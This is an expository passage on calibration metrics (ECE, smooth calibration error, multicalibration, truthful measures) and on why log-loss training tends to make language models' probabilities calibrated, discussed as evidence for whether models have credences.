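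The third theory gives accuracy a larger role. In his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes and wants. Karl's behaviour alone doesn't settle this. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever her credence in rain, multiplied by how much she dislikes getting wet, is more than 1, which is how much she dislikes carrying it. She might have credence 0.7 in rain and a dislike of getting wet of 2, or credence 0.1 and a dislike of 20. Lewis therefore adds a principle of charity, which says we should interpret Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to, roughly what we would have believed and wanted in his place. If the woman has just looked at a black sky, this principle favours interpreting her credence as 0.7.

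The principle of charity rules out interpretations on which someone is wrong about nearly everything. The forecaster who swaps his labels says 10% on mostly wet days and 60% on mostly dry ones. Suppose he also carries an umbrella when he says 10% and leaves it at home when he says 60%. It is much more reasonable to conclude that he thinks rain likely on the 10% days and uses the figures in a strange way than that he thinks rain unlikely and likes carrying an umbrella in dry weather.

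Charity doesn't rule out ordinary overconfidence. An interpreter who says that the woman with the $75 ticket has a credence of only 0.65 in her answer must also say that she wants to lose money or doesn't understand what a ticket is. It is more charitable overall to say that she overlooked some evidence against her answer, as people often do. Lewis's principle also concerns what a person ought to believe in her situation, so it can allow for misleading evidence, such as an outdated textbook. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended a stronger version, on which most of a person's beliefs must be true in the interpreter's view.

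Lewis's theory therefore supports requiring that a system's credences, taken together, be roughly reasonable given its evidence. If the evidence is good, such credences will be somewhat accurate, but no particular gap between the system's confidence in claims and how often they are true marks the point where it stops having credences. If a language model gave 10% to well-supported claims and 90% to refuted ones on every subject, but relied on the well-supported claims in everything it did, the sensible conclusion would be that we had misread its percentages.

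## Which measure of calibration bears on credence?

The same predictions can be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on another, and some measures give a forecaster a better score for concealing what she knows. Anyone who wants to use calibration as evidence about credences therefore has to choose a measure.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers most often use expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a system's answers into bins by confidence, as they would for a reliability diagram, and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The formula in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* is

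ECE = Σ (n(m)/n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

where n is the total number of answers, n(m) is the number in bin m, acc(m) is the share of those that are right, and conf(m) is their average confidence. The quiz-taker who was right on 85 of her 100 90% answers and 60 of her 100 60% answers has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.025. The largest gap in any bin, here 0.05, is the maximum calibration error, which the same paper recommends for high-risk applications. Like the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition, ECE is 0 for both the base-rate forecaster A and the better-informed B.

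Researchers need bins because a neural network rarely gives the same probability twice, but errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a model is 62% confident in 100 answers, of which 78 are right, and 78% confident in another 100, of which 62 are right. A single bin from 60% to 80% has an average confidence of 70%, and 70% of its answers are right. The bin adds 0 to the ECE, although the model's confidence is 16 points off in both groups and higher in the group with fewer right answers.

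ECE can also change sharply when the predictions hardly change at all, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, show with an example of this kind. Take two claims, one true and one false. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of its 0.5 claims are true. Now suppose that it gives 0.49 to the true claim and 0.51 to the false one. Each prediction forms its own group, each is 0.51 away from the outcome, and the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.51. (If the model gives 0.51 to the true claim instead, the ECE is 0.49.)

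When predictions are binned, the ECE depends on the number of bins. Ten equal bins have a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two predictions and gives an ECE of 0.51. With eleven equal bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin and the ECE is 0. Błasiok and colleagues cite two teams who found that changing the number of bins can also change which of two real models looks better calibrated.

Such jumps make ECE a poor guide to credences. Someone with credence 0.49 in a claim would bet, hedge and plan almost exactly as she would with credence 0.5. On a functionalist view the two states are nearly the same, so a measure that gives one a perfect score and the other a terrible score does not reflect anything important about the credence.

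### Distance to the nearest calibrated predictions

Błasiok and colleagues propose to ask instead how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. They call this the distance from calibration:

distance(f) = minimum, over all perfectly calibrated g, of the average of |f(x) − g(x)|

Here f(x) is the system's prediction for input x, and g is any other set of predictions for the same inputs. The only perfectly calibrated predictions for the two claims are 0.5 for both, or 1 for the true claim and 0 for the false one. A model's predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 are each 0.01 away from 0.5, so its distance from calibration is 0.01.

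Calibration distance is hard to calculate. Qiao (2026) proved in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that finding it exactly is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large problems. Estimating it from a sample is also difficult, because the sample size needed can grow with the number of possible inputs, and a language model, which accepts any text, has an enormous number of them.

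Smooth calibration error, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008, is easier to calculate. Imagine a critic who wants to show that a system's predictions are off. She gives each prediction v a weight w(v) between −1 and 1, which is positive where she thinks the predictions are too low and negative where she thinks they are too high. Her score is the average of

w(v) × (outcome − v)

and the smooth calibration error is the highest score she can get. The one restriction is that her weights may not differ by more than the predictions do. Without it, she could give 0.49 a weight of 1 and 0.51 a weight of −1, and her score on the two claims would be 0.51, which is the ECE. With it, the two weights can be at most 0.02 apart, and her best score is 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.02, or about 0.005.

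Błasiok and colleagues proved that smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of the smallest distance from calibration that is compatible with the predictions and outcomes. The actual distance can be larger, up to roughly the square root of the smallest one, because it also depends on which inputs received which predictions. A model with a smooth error of 0.01 might be 0.01 from calibration, or something like 0.1. They showed that no measure that ignores the inputs can do much better in general. So a researcher who has only a list of confidences and outcomes can't know exactly how far a model is from calibration.

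### Questions with several possible answers

So far each prediction has been a single number, but a system that chooses among several answers gives a probability to each of them. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for snow, rain and dry weather. There are three things we might ask of her:

- **Top-answer calibration:** on days when the outcome she thinks likeliest gets 60%, that outcome happens 60% of the time.
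- **Class-wise calibration:** for each outcome separately, it happens on 30% of the days when she gives it 30%, and so on for her other figures.
- **Full calibration:** on days when she gives 10% to snow, 30% to rain and 60% to dry weather, it snows on 10%, rains on 30% and stays dry on 60%.

Top-answer calibration is the most common of the three, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), but a forecaster can easily have it without the others. If she gives (60%, 30%, 10%) every day and the actual frequencies are (60%, 10%, 30%), she is calibrated on her top answer but wrong about the other two outcomes.

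Even top-answer and class-wise calibration together don't guarantee full calibration. The figures in the following table come from *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019), with weather in place of the paper's abstract classes. The forecaster makes each of the six forecasts equally often.

| Forecast (snow, rain, dry) | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|
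| 10%, 30%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 0%, 70%, 30% |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 70%, 0%, 30% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |

She always gives her top answer 60%, and it is right 60% of the time on average. She is also calibrated on each kind of weather. For example, she gives snow 10% only in the first two rows, and it snows on 20% of the days in one and on none in the other, which averages 10%. But in every row, the actual frequencies differ from her forecast.

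*Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) describes a similar gap in an image-recognition network. After temperature scaling, the network was nearly calibrated on its top answers but far from class-wise calibrated.

For credences, the less likely answers matter as much as the top one, because a system that has credences has one in each possible answer. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine two systems looking at the same picture of a road. Both are 90% sure that nothing is there, but one assigns the remaining 10% to a person and the other to an animal. A measure that tests only the top answer can't distinguish the two systems, although a car should probably respond differently to a person than to an animal.

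Full calibration would be the most informative of the three measures, but it is often impossible to check because researchers need many cases with the same, or nearly the same, set of probabilities. Three-way forecasts can provide enough of these cases, but a language model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens, so almost no set of probabilities will recur.

### Subgroups and grouping loss

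A system can also be calibrated overall and miscalibrated on every subject. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to all its answers on a quiz with equal numbers of geography and history questions. It gets 90% of the geography questions and 50% of the history questions right. Its overall ECE is 0, because 70% of its answers are right, but its ECE in each subject is 0.2.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* because of its consequences for fairness. A lender's algorithm might give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that is the community's average repayment rate, the algorithm is perfectly calibrated for the community, yet it treats reliable borrowers there as bad risks. The paper proposes a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be approximately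 calibrated on every group in a specified collection, where the groups may overlap.

The collection can't contain every possible group, because one of those groups is the questions the model got wrong, and any model that ever made a confident mistake would fail on it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to fairly large groups that can be identified from the data about each case with a limited amount of computation, such as people who share four particular attributes. A group may do better than predicted by luck, but they think we can expect the predictor to have taken the group into account if a simple rule could have identified it from the data beforehand.

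Multicalibration also partly answers the question of which propositions count as similar. Forecaster B, who gave a 60% chance of rain whether the wind was westerly or easterly, was calibrated over all those days together but miscalibrated once they were divided by wind direction. She fails multicalibration if her data included the wind direction, whatever grouping she had in mind. Someone still has to decide how complicated the groups may be, but that is easier than finding the one correct grouping.

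Grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities differ among cases that receive the same prediction. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a cancer test that assigns a risk of 60% to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The group might consist of two subgroups of equal size, one in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20% do. With the Brier score, grouping loss is the average variance of the true probabilities within such groups, which is 0.4² = 0.16 in this example.

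The average score of any predictor is the sum of its calibration loss, its grouping loss and an irreducible loss that would remain even if the predictor gave the true probabilities. Suppose each of the quiz model's geography answers has a 90% chance of being right and each of its history answers has a 50% chance. The calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the irreducible loss is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The total is 0.21, the Brier score for giving 70% to every answer when 70% are right.

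Researchers can't observe the true probabilities, but they can estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing cases with the same stated confidence into groups. If a model's 70% answers fall into two equal groups, of which 60% and 80% are right, the grouping loss on those answers is at least 0.1² = 0.01. Using a more careful version of this method, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in existing image and language networks, especially on data unlike their training data.

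When a question already has an answer, "true probability" can only mean probability relative to some body of information. Phoenix, for example, either is or isn't larger than Denver. A person who has credence 0.7 in each of 100 claims, and has no information that separates the true ones from the false ones, isn't making a mistake. A high grouping loss shows that a system ignored a relevant difference only if the system had access to it. Even then, it may show only that the system doesn't know its own strengths. Many people are as confident about history as about geography without good reason, and they still have credences.

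### Measures that reward misreporting

Calibration measures compare outcomes with the probabilities a forecaster announces, which may not be her credences. Seidenfeld's forecaster, for example, could improve her record by saying 50% when her evidence supported 90%. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the real probabilities gets the best expected score, or nearly the best, by announcing them. They found that the existing calibration measures were all far from truthful.

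In one of their examples, the weather runs in three-day cycles. The first day is wet or dry with equal probability, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster who knows this says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 cycles, the frequency of rain on her 50% days will typically differ from 50% by about four percentage points, by chance. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, he says 50% again on the second day, when he knows it will be dry. If it doesn't rain, he says 50% on the third day, when he knows it will be wet. Exactly half of his 50% days are therefore wet, and he is perfectly calibrated because he pretends to be unsure on days when he is certain.

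This trick requires the forecaster to learn the outcomes as he goes, which a language model taking a test normally doesn't do. A simpler trick works for forecasters who must give all their predictions in advance. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who knows and reports each probability will almost never use the same figure twice. Without bins, each event forms its own group with a frequency of 0 or 1, so her ECE is at least 1/3. Someone who says 50% every time gets an ECE of about 0.004 over 10,000 events. Someone who says 51% every time is slightly miscalibrated, but his ECE is still only about 0.01.

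Binning and smoothing reduce how much honesty can hurt a forecaster's score, but they don't remove the incentive to misreport. Hartline and colleagues proved that, for the known measures, including smooth calibration error and distance from calibration, a forecaster never gets a worse score by replacing all her forecasts with their average, whatever the outcomes. Other measures have different faults. U-calibration, for instance, is based on how well forecasts serve people who make decisions with them, and it can reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, according to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025).

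Given these results, if ECE is measured without bins, a program that always prints 50% would be more likely to get a low score than a person who honestly reports accurate, finely graded credences. In that comparison, a low ECE would be evidence against credences. Sensible bins reduce this problem, but it could return if developers select or train models for low calibration error. They might then get a model that states average figures, which don't reflect whatever information it has about particular questions.

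Proper scoring rules don't have this problem, but they measure more than calibration. Forecaster A, for example, is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.21.

Hartline and colleagues' own measure, averaged two-bin calibration error, is truthful and goes to 0 for calibrated forecasters as the sample grows. For each threshold between 0 and 1, a tester splits the predictions into those below it and the rest. In each part she adds up the differences between prediction and outcome and squares the total. She adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of predictions, and averages the result over all thresholds. For the two claims that received 0.49 and 0.51, only thresholds between those figures separate them, and the error is 0.0026.

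We can see why the measure is truthful by looking at one part. The expected square of the difference between the total of the predictions and the number of events is the squared gap between that total and the expected number of events, plus the variance of the number of events. The forecaster can reduce the gap to 0 by telling the truth. If the events are independent, the variances add up to the same total however she divides the predictions, so she gains nothing by rearranging them. Standard binned measures, however, divide by the number of predictions in each bin, which she can influence.

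Knowledge makes little difference to a forecaster's score, even on a truthful measure. If one forecaster knows each event's probability and another knows only the average, the first has a lower expected error, but her advantage shrinks towards 0 as the number of events grows. Reporting what she knows no longer raises her expected error, and we can't expect more than that from a measure of calibration.

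### What counts as success for a language model

Researchers can apply any of these measures to a language model at three levels, which differ in the event that has to happen for a probability to count as right:

| Level | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | The probability the model gives to a token | That token comes next in the text |
| Answer-level | The total probability of all wordings of an answer | The answer is right |
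| Verbal | The figure the model states | The claim it is about is true |

Next-token calibration concerns what people write. If the test texts often repeat a popular myth, a well-calibrated model will give the myth's words a probability that matches how often writers repeat it. Predicting the next token amounts to predicting which answer is true only when the text that follows is sure to be right, as when an answer key follows a multiple-choice question. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a single letter expresses the whole answer in the multiple-choice case.

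Measuring calibration on open questions requires a way to group different wordings of the same answer, such as "David Fincher" and "Fincher". Nakkiran and colleagues have the model answer each question many times, and use another language model to reduce every response to a short standard answer. They take the share of responses that give the most common answer as the model's confidence, and check whether that answer is right. This is a form of top-answer calibration, and the result depends on the grouping rule, so a model may be calibrated under one rule but not another.

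Verbal calibration differs from the other measures because the model states its confidence figure as part of the text. Suppose that people who write "I'm 90% sure" are right only 70% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly will be calibrated on the next token, since it writes "90%" exactly as often as they do, but it will be as overconfident as they are in the figures it states.

These levels can disagree even about a single answer. Li, He and Li (2026) write in *Beyond Calibration* that an LLM "has no single probability for an answer." For 480 pairs of questions, they asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a case and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" in each pair should sum to 1. On average, the sum fell short by 0.26 when they read the probabilities from the first token of the reply, and was too high by 0.05 when they asked the model to state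 them. A calibration result at one level therefore can't be assumed to hold at another, and choosing the level closest to the model's real confidence, if it has one, requires more than calibration results.

### From averages to single propositions

A credence is an attitude to one proposition, such as that Phoenix is larger than Denver, but every calibration measure averages over many propositions. The wider the average, the less we can infer from it about any one proposition. The quiz model has an overall ECE of 0, which could be because it has a suitable degree of confidence in each answer, because it has learned its average score, or because an engineer set its temperature so that the average came out right.

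Calibration on many subgroups of questions rules out the simpler explanations, provided that nobody announces the subgroups in advance. If the developers know that the test will compare geography with history, they can set a separate temperature for each subject, and the model will pass using only two facts about its own accuracy. If the testers instead choose the groups after the developers have finished, they might pick questions about small countries, about recent events, with a popular wrong answer, or with a misleading hint. To pass on all of these, the model's stated probabilities have to vary with many of the things that affect whether it is right. We expect the same of a person's credences, which respond to whatever evidence she has, not just to kinds of evidence chosen beforehand.

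A test of this kind needs many questions. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 70% to its answers on 100 questions in each of 50 groups, the share of right answers will be more than nine points away from 70% in two or three groups by chance.

Another test, which applies to each proposition separately, is whether a model answers logically related questions consistently. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each of 100 claims, of which 50 are true. Asked about the negations, it gives 0.9 to 50 of them, of which 45 are true, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 5 are true. It is perfectly calibrated on both sets of questions, yet its probabilities for a claim and its negation always sum to 1.4 or 0.6. Li and colleagues recommend such checks because they need no answer key and reveal inconsistencies that averages hide. The model had useful information about the claims but used it only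 when the question contained a "not", which makes it harder to say how confident it was in any of them.

Even perfect calibration on every subgroup would be a property only of a system's outputs. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a procedure that adjusts any predictor's probabilities until they are multicalibrated for a given collection of groups, without making them less accurate. The program that makes the adjustments need not be much larger than the programs that identify the groups. An engineer could attach it to a language model's output, and the combined system would pass the testers' subgroup test if the collection included their groups, without any change inside the model. A table listing the true probability of every event would also be multicalibrated for any collection of groups.

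The adjusted system does now respond to many features of each question, which is part of what a credence does, and this is a reason to prefer subgroup calibration to a single pooled score. But a credence also affects what its owner does. Calibration measures use only probabilities and outcomes, so a system whose probabilities affect nothing else it does can score as well as one that relies on them for every decision.

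## Why does training on log loss tend to produce calibrated probabilities?

Developers train base models to lower log loss, which depends only on the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and not to do well on any measure of calibration. Calibration often follows anyway, and the popular explanation is that log loss rewards true probabilities, which are calibrated. This is correct about log loss, but it doesn't explain what happens in a real network, which never reaches the true probabilities.

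### Expected log loss is lowest at the true probabilities

Suppose that, after a certain context, token k comes next with true probability q(k), and the model gives it probability p(k). The model's expected log loss is

L(p) = −Σ q(k) ln p(k)

Adding and subtracting Σ q(k) ln q(k) splits this into two terms:

L(p) = −Σ q(k) ln q(k) + Σ q(k) ln(q(k)/p(k))

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures how unpredictable the next token is, and no model can change it. The second is the divergence of the model's distribution from the true one (in full, the Kullback-Leibler divergence). To prove that log loss is proper, we have to show that the divergence is never negative. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, and the two sides are equal only when x = 1. Taking x = p(k)/q(k) and summing over the tokens that have some chance of coming next gives

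−divergence = Σ q(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)) ≤ Σ q(k) × (p(k)/q(k) − 1) = Σ p(k) − Σ q(k) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the q(k) sum to 1 and the p(k) sum to at most 1. So the divergence is at least 0, and it equals 0 only if p(k) = q(k) for every token. Therefore only the true distribution minimizes the expected loss.

For example, suppose that a model gives 70% to a continuation that occurs 60% of the time, and 30% to the only alternative. Its expected loss is

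−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats,

where a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. If the model gave 60%, its expected loss would be 0.673 nats, which is the entropy. The mistake costs 0.023 nats per prediction. That sounds small, but a model that gave 50% to each continuation would have an expected loss of 0.693, so 70% is slightly worse than having no opinion. Giving 90% would cost 0.311 nats more than giving 60%.

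Training adjusts the model's raw scores to reduce the expected loss. With two possible tokens, the difference between their scores is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the slope of the expected loss with respect to the log-odds is p − q. At p = 70% the slope is 0.1, so training lowers the first token's score. The slope is zero only when p = q.

However, most long stretches of text occur only once in the training data, so they have no individual frequencies for the network to match. The network has to treat many different contexts alike, and whether its probabilities match the frequencies depends on how it groups them.

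### A lower loss does not mean better calibration

The popular argument can be set out as follows:

1. Expected log loss is lowest when a model gives the true probabilities.
2. Training minimises log loss.
3. True probabilities are calibrated.
4. Therefore, training produces calibrated probabilities.

Premise 2 is the weak point, because training lowers the loss only as far as the network's design and the training method allow. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) call the conclusion a folklore belief and point out that it is false in general, although it appears in the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library.

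A network with a lower log loss isn't necessarily better calibrated, even if its predictions are closer to the truth. In the rain example, once C's 0% forecasts became 1%, his log loss was lower than that of the base-rate forecaster A (0.59 against 0.61), although A was perfectly calibrated and C was not.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains such cases by splitting a predictor's loss into two parts, much as Murphy split the Brier score. The calibration error is the loss that the best correction would remove, which is 0.13 for C. The refinement error is the loss that remains, and it is lower for a model that separates the cases better. A model's total loss can fall while its calibration gets worse, if its refinement error falls by more than its calibration error rises.

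Berta and colleagues trained an image-recognition network and estimated both errors throughout training. The two errors reached their lowest points at different times, and neither was at its lowest when the total loss was. This is probably because the network learns to separate the training images almost perfectly, so very high confidence is justified on those images but excessive on new ones. Berta and colleagues also proved that the two minima can occur at different points in a much simpler setting, logistic regression with many input variables.

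Even the lowest loss that a type of model can achieve may leave it badly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example that uses a formula of the same shape as the toy rain formula, with one input x. In the negative cases, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in the positive cases it is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The two kinds are equally common. So every case with x above 1 is positive, every case with x below −1 is negative, and cases in between are equally likely to be either. The formula with the lowest log loss is roughly

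p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.45x))

The formula gives 70% to cases that are positive only half the time and 90% to cases that are always positive, and its log loss is about 0.42. A formula that gave every case 50% would be perfectly calibrated but would have a log loss of 0.69, so minimising the loss moves the formula away from calibration.

### When remapping the outputs doesn't help

Błasiok and colleagues therefore replace the requirement of a global minimum with a weaker, local condition. A remapping is a rule that replaces each probability a model gives with another, such as "wherever the model gives 70%, give 60%". Recalibration applies such a rule. In the simplest version of their result, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping would lower its expected loss. This holds for log loss and any other loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true probability.

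A miscalibrated predictor could lower its log loss by remapping its probabilities. For example, if only 60% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true, changing 70% to 60% would reduce the loss by an average of 0.023 nats per claim. If the predictor is calibrated, 70% of those claims are true, and changing 70% to any other figure would raise the expected loss because log loss is proper. The same is true of every other probability it uses.

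A forecaster can meet this condition even if its loss is high. Forecaster A, which always gives the base rate, meets it because no other single figure would have a lower loss. A network's probabilities can therefore be far from the truth and still be calibrated, as long as no remapping of them would lower the loss.

No real network will meet the condition exactly, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version that holds approximately. They allow only gradual remappings, in which the adjustment changes no faster than the prediction does. For example, the adjustments to 0.70 and 0.72 can differ by at most 0.02. They call the most that a gradual remapping can take off the expected loss the post-processing gap. For the squared loss, they prove that

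(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

The smooth calibration error, as explained earlier, is the best score of a critic who weights predictions up or down, and whose weights also have to change gradually. The proof of the first inequality turns her weights into corrections. Suppose her best score is s, so that the average of w(v) × (outcome − v) is s. Move each prediction v to v + s × w(v). Its squared error becomes

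(outcome − v)² − 2s × w(v) × (outcome − v) + s² × w(v)²

On average, the middle term subtracts 2s², and the last term adds at most s², because the weights lie between −1 and 1. The remapping therefore lowers the loss by at least s². So if no gradual remapping can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

The second inequality gives the converse. The adjustments in any gradual remapping are weights that the critic could have used, so the remapping can't reduce the loss by more than twice her best score. Gradual remappings can therefore hardly improve a nearly calibrated predictor.

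For log loss, the remapping has to act on the log-odds and not directly on the probability. Log loss has no upper limit, so a tiny adjustment to a probability near 0 can save a great deal. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) treats log loss in the same way, because many models learn log-odds and turn them into probabilities only at the last step. The result for log loss is

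2 × (error)² ≤ gap ≤ 4 × (error)

where the error is a version of smooth calibration error for log-odds, which is never smaller than the ordinary version. We can check this on a model that always gives 70% when the frequency is 60%. Remapping would save 0.0226 nats, so its smooth calibration error can be at most the square root of 0.0113, or about 0.106. Its actual error is 0.1.

The converse becomes weaker if remappings can be abrupt and if the loss can be any proper scoring rule. The model that gave 0.49 to a true claim and 0.51 to a false one has a smooth calibration error of only 0.005, but an abrupt remapping to 1 and 0 could remove its whole loss. One remedy is to add random noise to the predictions, which blurs such small differences. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) proves a limit on what this achieves. With noise of size σ and a smooth calibration error of about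 ε, there are predictors and proper scoring rules for which a remapping would still save an amount proportional to

σ + ε/σ

If ε is 0.0001, the sum has a minimum of 0.02, at σ = 0.01. This minimum is 200 times the calibration error, so corrections could still be worthwhile for some purposes even when the smooth calibration error is very low.

### Why large networks might meet the condition

The theorem shows that a network is calibrated if no gradual remapping of its probabilities would lower its loss much, but it doesn't show that training produces such a network. Błasiok and colleagues offer several reasons to expect large, well-trained networks to meet this condition.

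A network can compute a gradual remapping from one number to another with a few extra layers. If such a remapping would noticeably lower the loss, developers could get the benefit by adding layers or training for longer, and we wouldn't expect the developers of leading models to miss so easy an improvement. The training algorithm may also find simple improvements of this kind before training ends. The formula in the example above can't make them because its log-odds have to rise in a straight line with x, so its probability can't level off at 50% in the middle.

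One version of this idea is provable. Suppose that developers choose, from a family of predictors, the one with the lowest value of

expected loss + λ × complexity,

where complexity might be the number of layers. Suppose also that remapping any predictor in the family gives another one in the family, and adds at most 1 to its complexity. Then the post-processing gap of the chosen predictor is at most λ. If some remapping saved more than λ, the remapped predictor would have had a lower total, and the developers would have chosen it instead. If the loss is squared error and λ is 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

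Some researchers suspect that ordinary neural network training works as if it included such a complexity penalty, but nobody has established what the penalty would be. Błasiok and colleagues say that the link between their theorems and real networks is heuristic, and that they have no complete proof that training a network on natural data makes it calibrated.

The argument also needs the loss on new data to be hard to improve, but training lowers the loss on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why an earlier generation of image-recognition networks was badly calibrated. Developers trained those networks on small datasets until the networks fitted almost every example, so a correction that would have helped on new images would not have helped on the training images. Developers of language models use enormous amounts of text and often show the model each passage only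 once, so the loss on the training text is close to the loss on new text of the same kind.

More recent work replaces some of these assumptions with proofs, though for simpler models. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, point out that the earlier guarantee assumes access to the whole population of cases, when developers only have a sample, and that its measure of complexity is too abstract to use. They study a standard method instead, which minimises the average loss on a sample plus λ times the squared size of the fitted function. If remapping never takes a function out of the family, the smooth calibration error on the sample is at most

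√(λ + shortfall),

where the shortfall is how far the training algorithm stopped above the lowest possible total. On new data, the bound has two further terms, which shrink as the sample grows.

Fujisawa and Futami also show that the condition on the family is demanding. For models based on the Laplace kernel, a common type, it holds with a single input, as in recalibration, but fails with two or more. They still prove a bound in that case, but halving the part that depends on sample size takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times when the condition holds. In some of their experiments, a very large λ turned the model into a base-rate forecaster, which was almost perfectly calibrated but useless.

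Their results cover only yes-or-no outcomes. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the link between calibration and remapping to language models, including their probabilities for whole answers. They also assume that training leaves no easily learned improvements, and offer only partial theoretical support for this assumption.

### Rescaling a base model's probabilities

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter argument that applies directly to a model's probabilities for whole responses. Its explanation of why models state plausible falsehoods requires first showing that base models are at least roughly calibrated.

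Kalai and colleagues take all the responses to which the model gives a probability above a threshold of 1 divided by the number of possible errors. If the question is someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Let m be the total probability that the model gives to these responses, and d the share of the training data that consists of them. The paper defines the calibration error δ as the absolute difference between m and d.

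Now multiply the probability of every response above the threshold by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1 again. The expected log loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − d ln s + ln(s × m + 1 − m)

The term −d ln s appears because a share d of the training data gets s times its previous probability, and the last term comes from the rescaling. The slope of this curve at s = 1 is m − d, so its size is δ. If δ isn't 0, some value of s other than 1 lowers the loss. For example, if the model gives these responses a total of 70% and they make up 60% of the data, the loss is lowest at s = 0.64, where it is 0.023 nats lower than at s = 1. A model that could easily learn this rescaling would have done so during training, so δ should be small by the end.

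Like the argument from remapping, this one assumes only that one kind of adjustment wouldn't lower the loss. The model doesn't have to be close to the truth. Anyone with samples of the training data can check δ by comparing how often those samples and the model's own responses fall above the threshold.

But δ is a very coarse measure. It compares two totals at a single threshold, so it can be 0 even if the model gives some of the high-probability responses far too much probability and others far too little. Expected calibration error would detect many such errors. A model that gives every possible response the same probability also has a δ of 0, though it has learned nothing about the language. Kalai and colleagues compare δ to checking a weather forecaster only on days when her forecast is above some level, and seeing whether her average forecast matches the share of those days that were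 wet.

A model calibrated to the training data can still state falsehoods. Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday, and people in the training data usually answer such questions with a date. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it is calibrated, but a date it samples will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors are unavoidable if δ is small. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A program that looks up answers in a database, and otherwise says "I don't know", would avoid these errors, but it would have a large δ.

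### Where the guarantee stops

When its assumptions hold, the remapping argument guarantees calibration on average over data like the training data, but not in every subgroup. For example, the model that gives 70% to all its quiz answers gets 90% of the geography questions and 50% of the history questions right. No remapping can improve its loss, because every answer gets the same figure and that figure already matches its overall accuracy. An adjustment that also took the subject into account would lower its log loss from 0.611 to 0.509.

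Błasiok and colleagues extend their theorem to adjustments that depend on the input as well as the prediction. If no adjustment in a given collection would reduce the loss much, the model is approximately calibrated on the groups that those adjustments pick out. So a large network that can easily tell geography from history should be calibrated on both. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for groups that the network can't recognise, and it guarantees little for rare ones. If a model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, but does so in only one case out of every 10,000, the mistake adds just 0.0000023 nats to its average loss, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to correct it.

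The guarantee also doesn't cover new kinds of data. Nakkiran and colleagues note that a model is calibrated on a particular test only if its loss is hard to improve on that test's questions, not just on the training data as a whole. They consider this plausible if similar questions make up a reasonably large part of the training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. The question is easy, but it may rarely appear in that form in training data.

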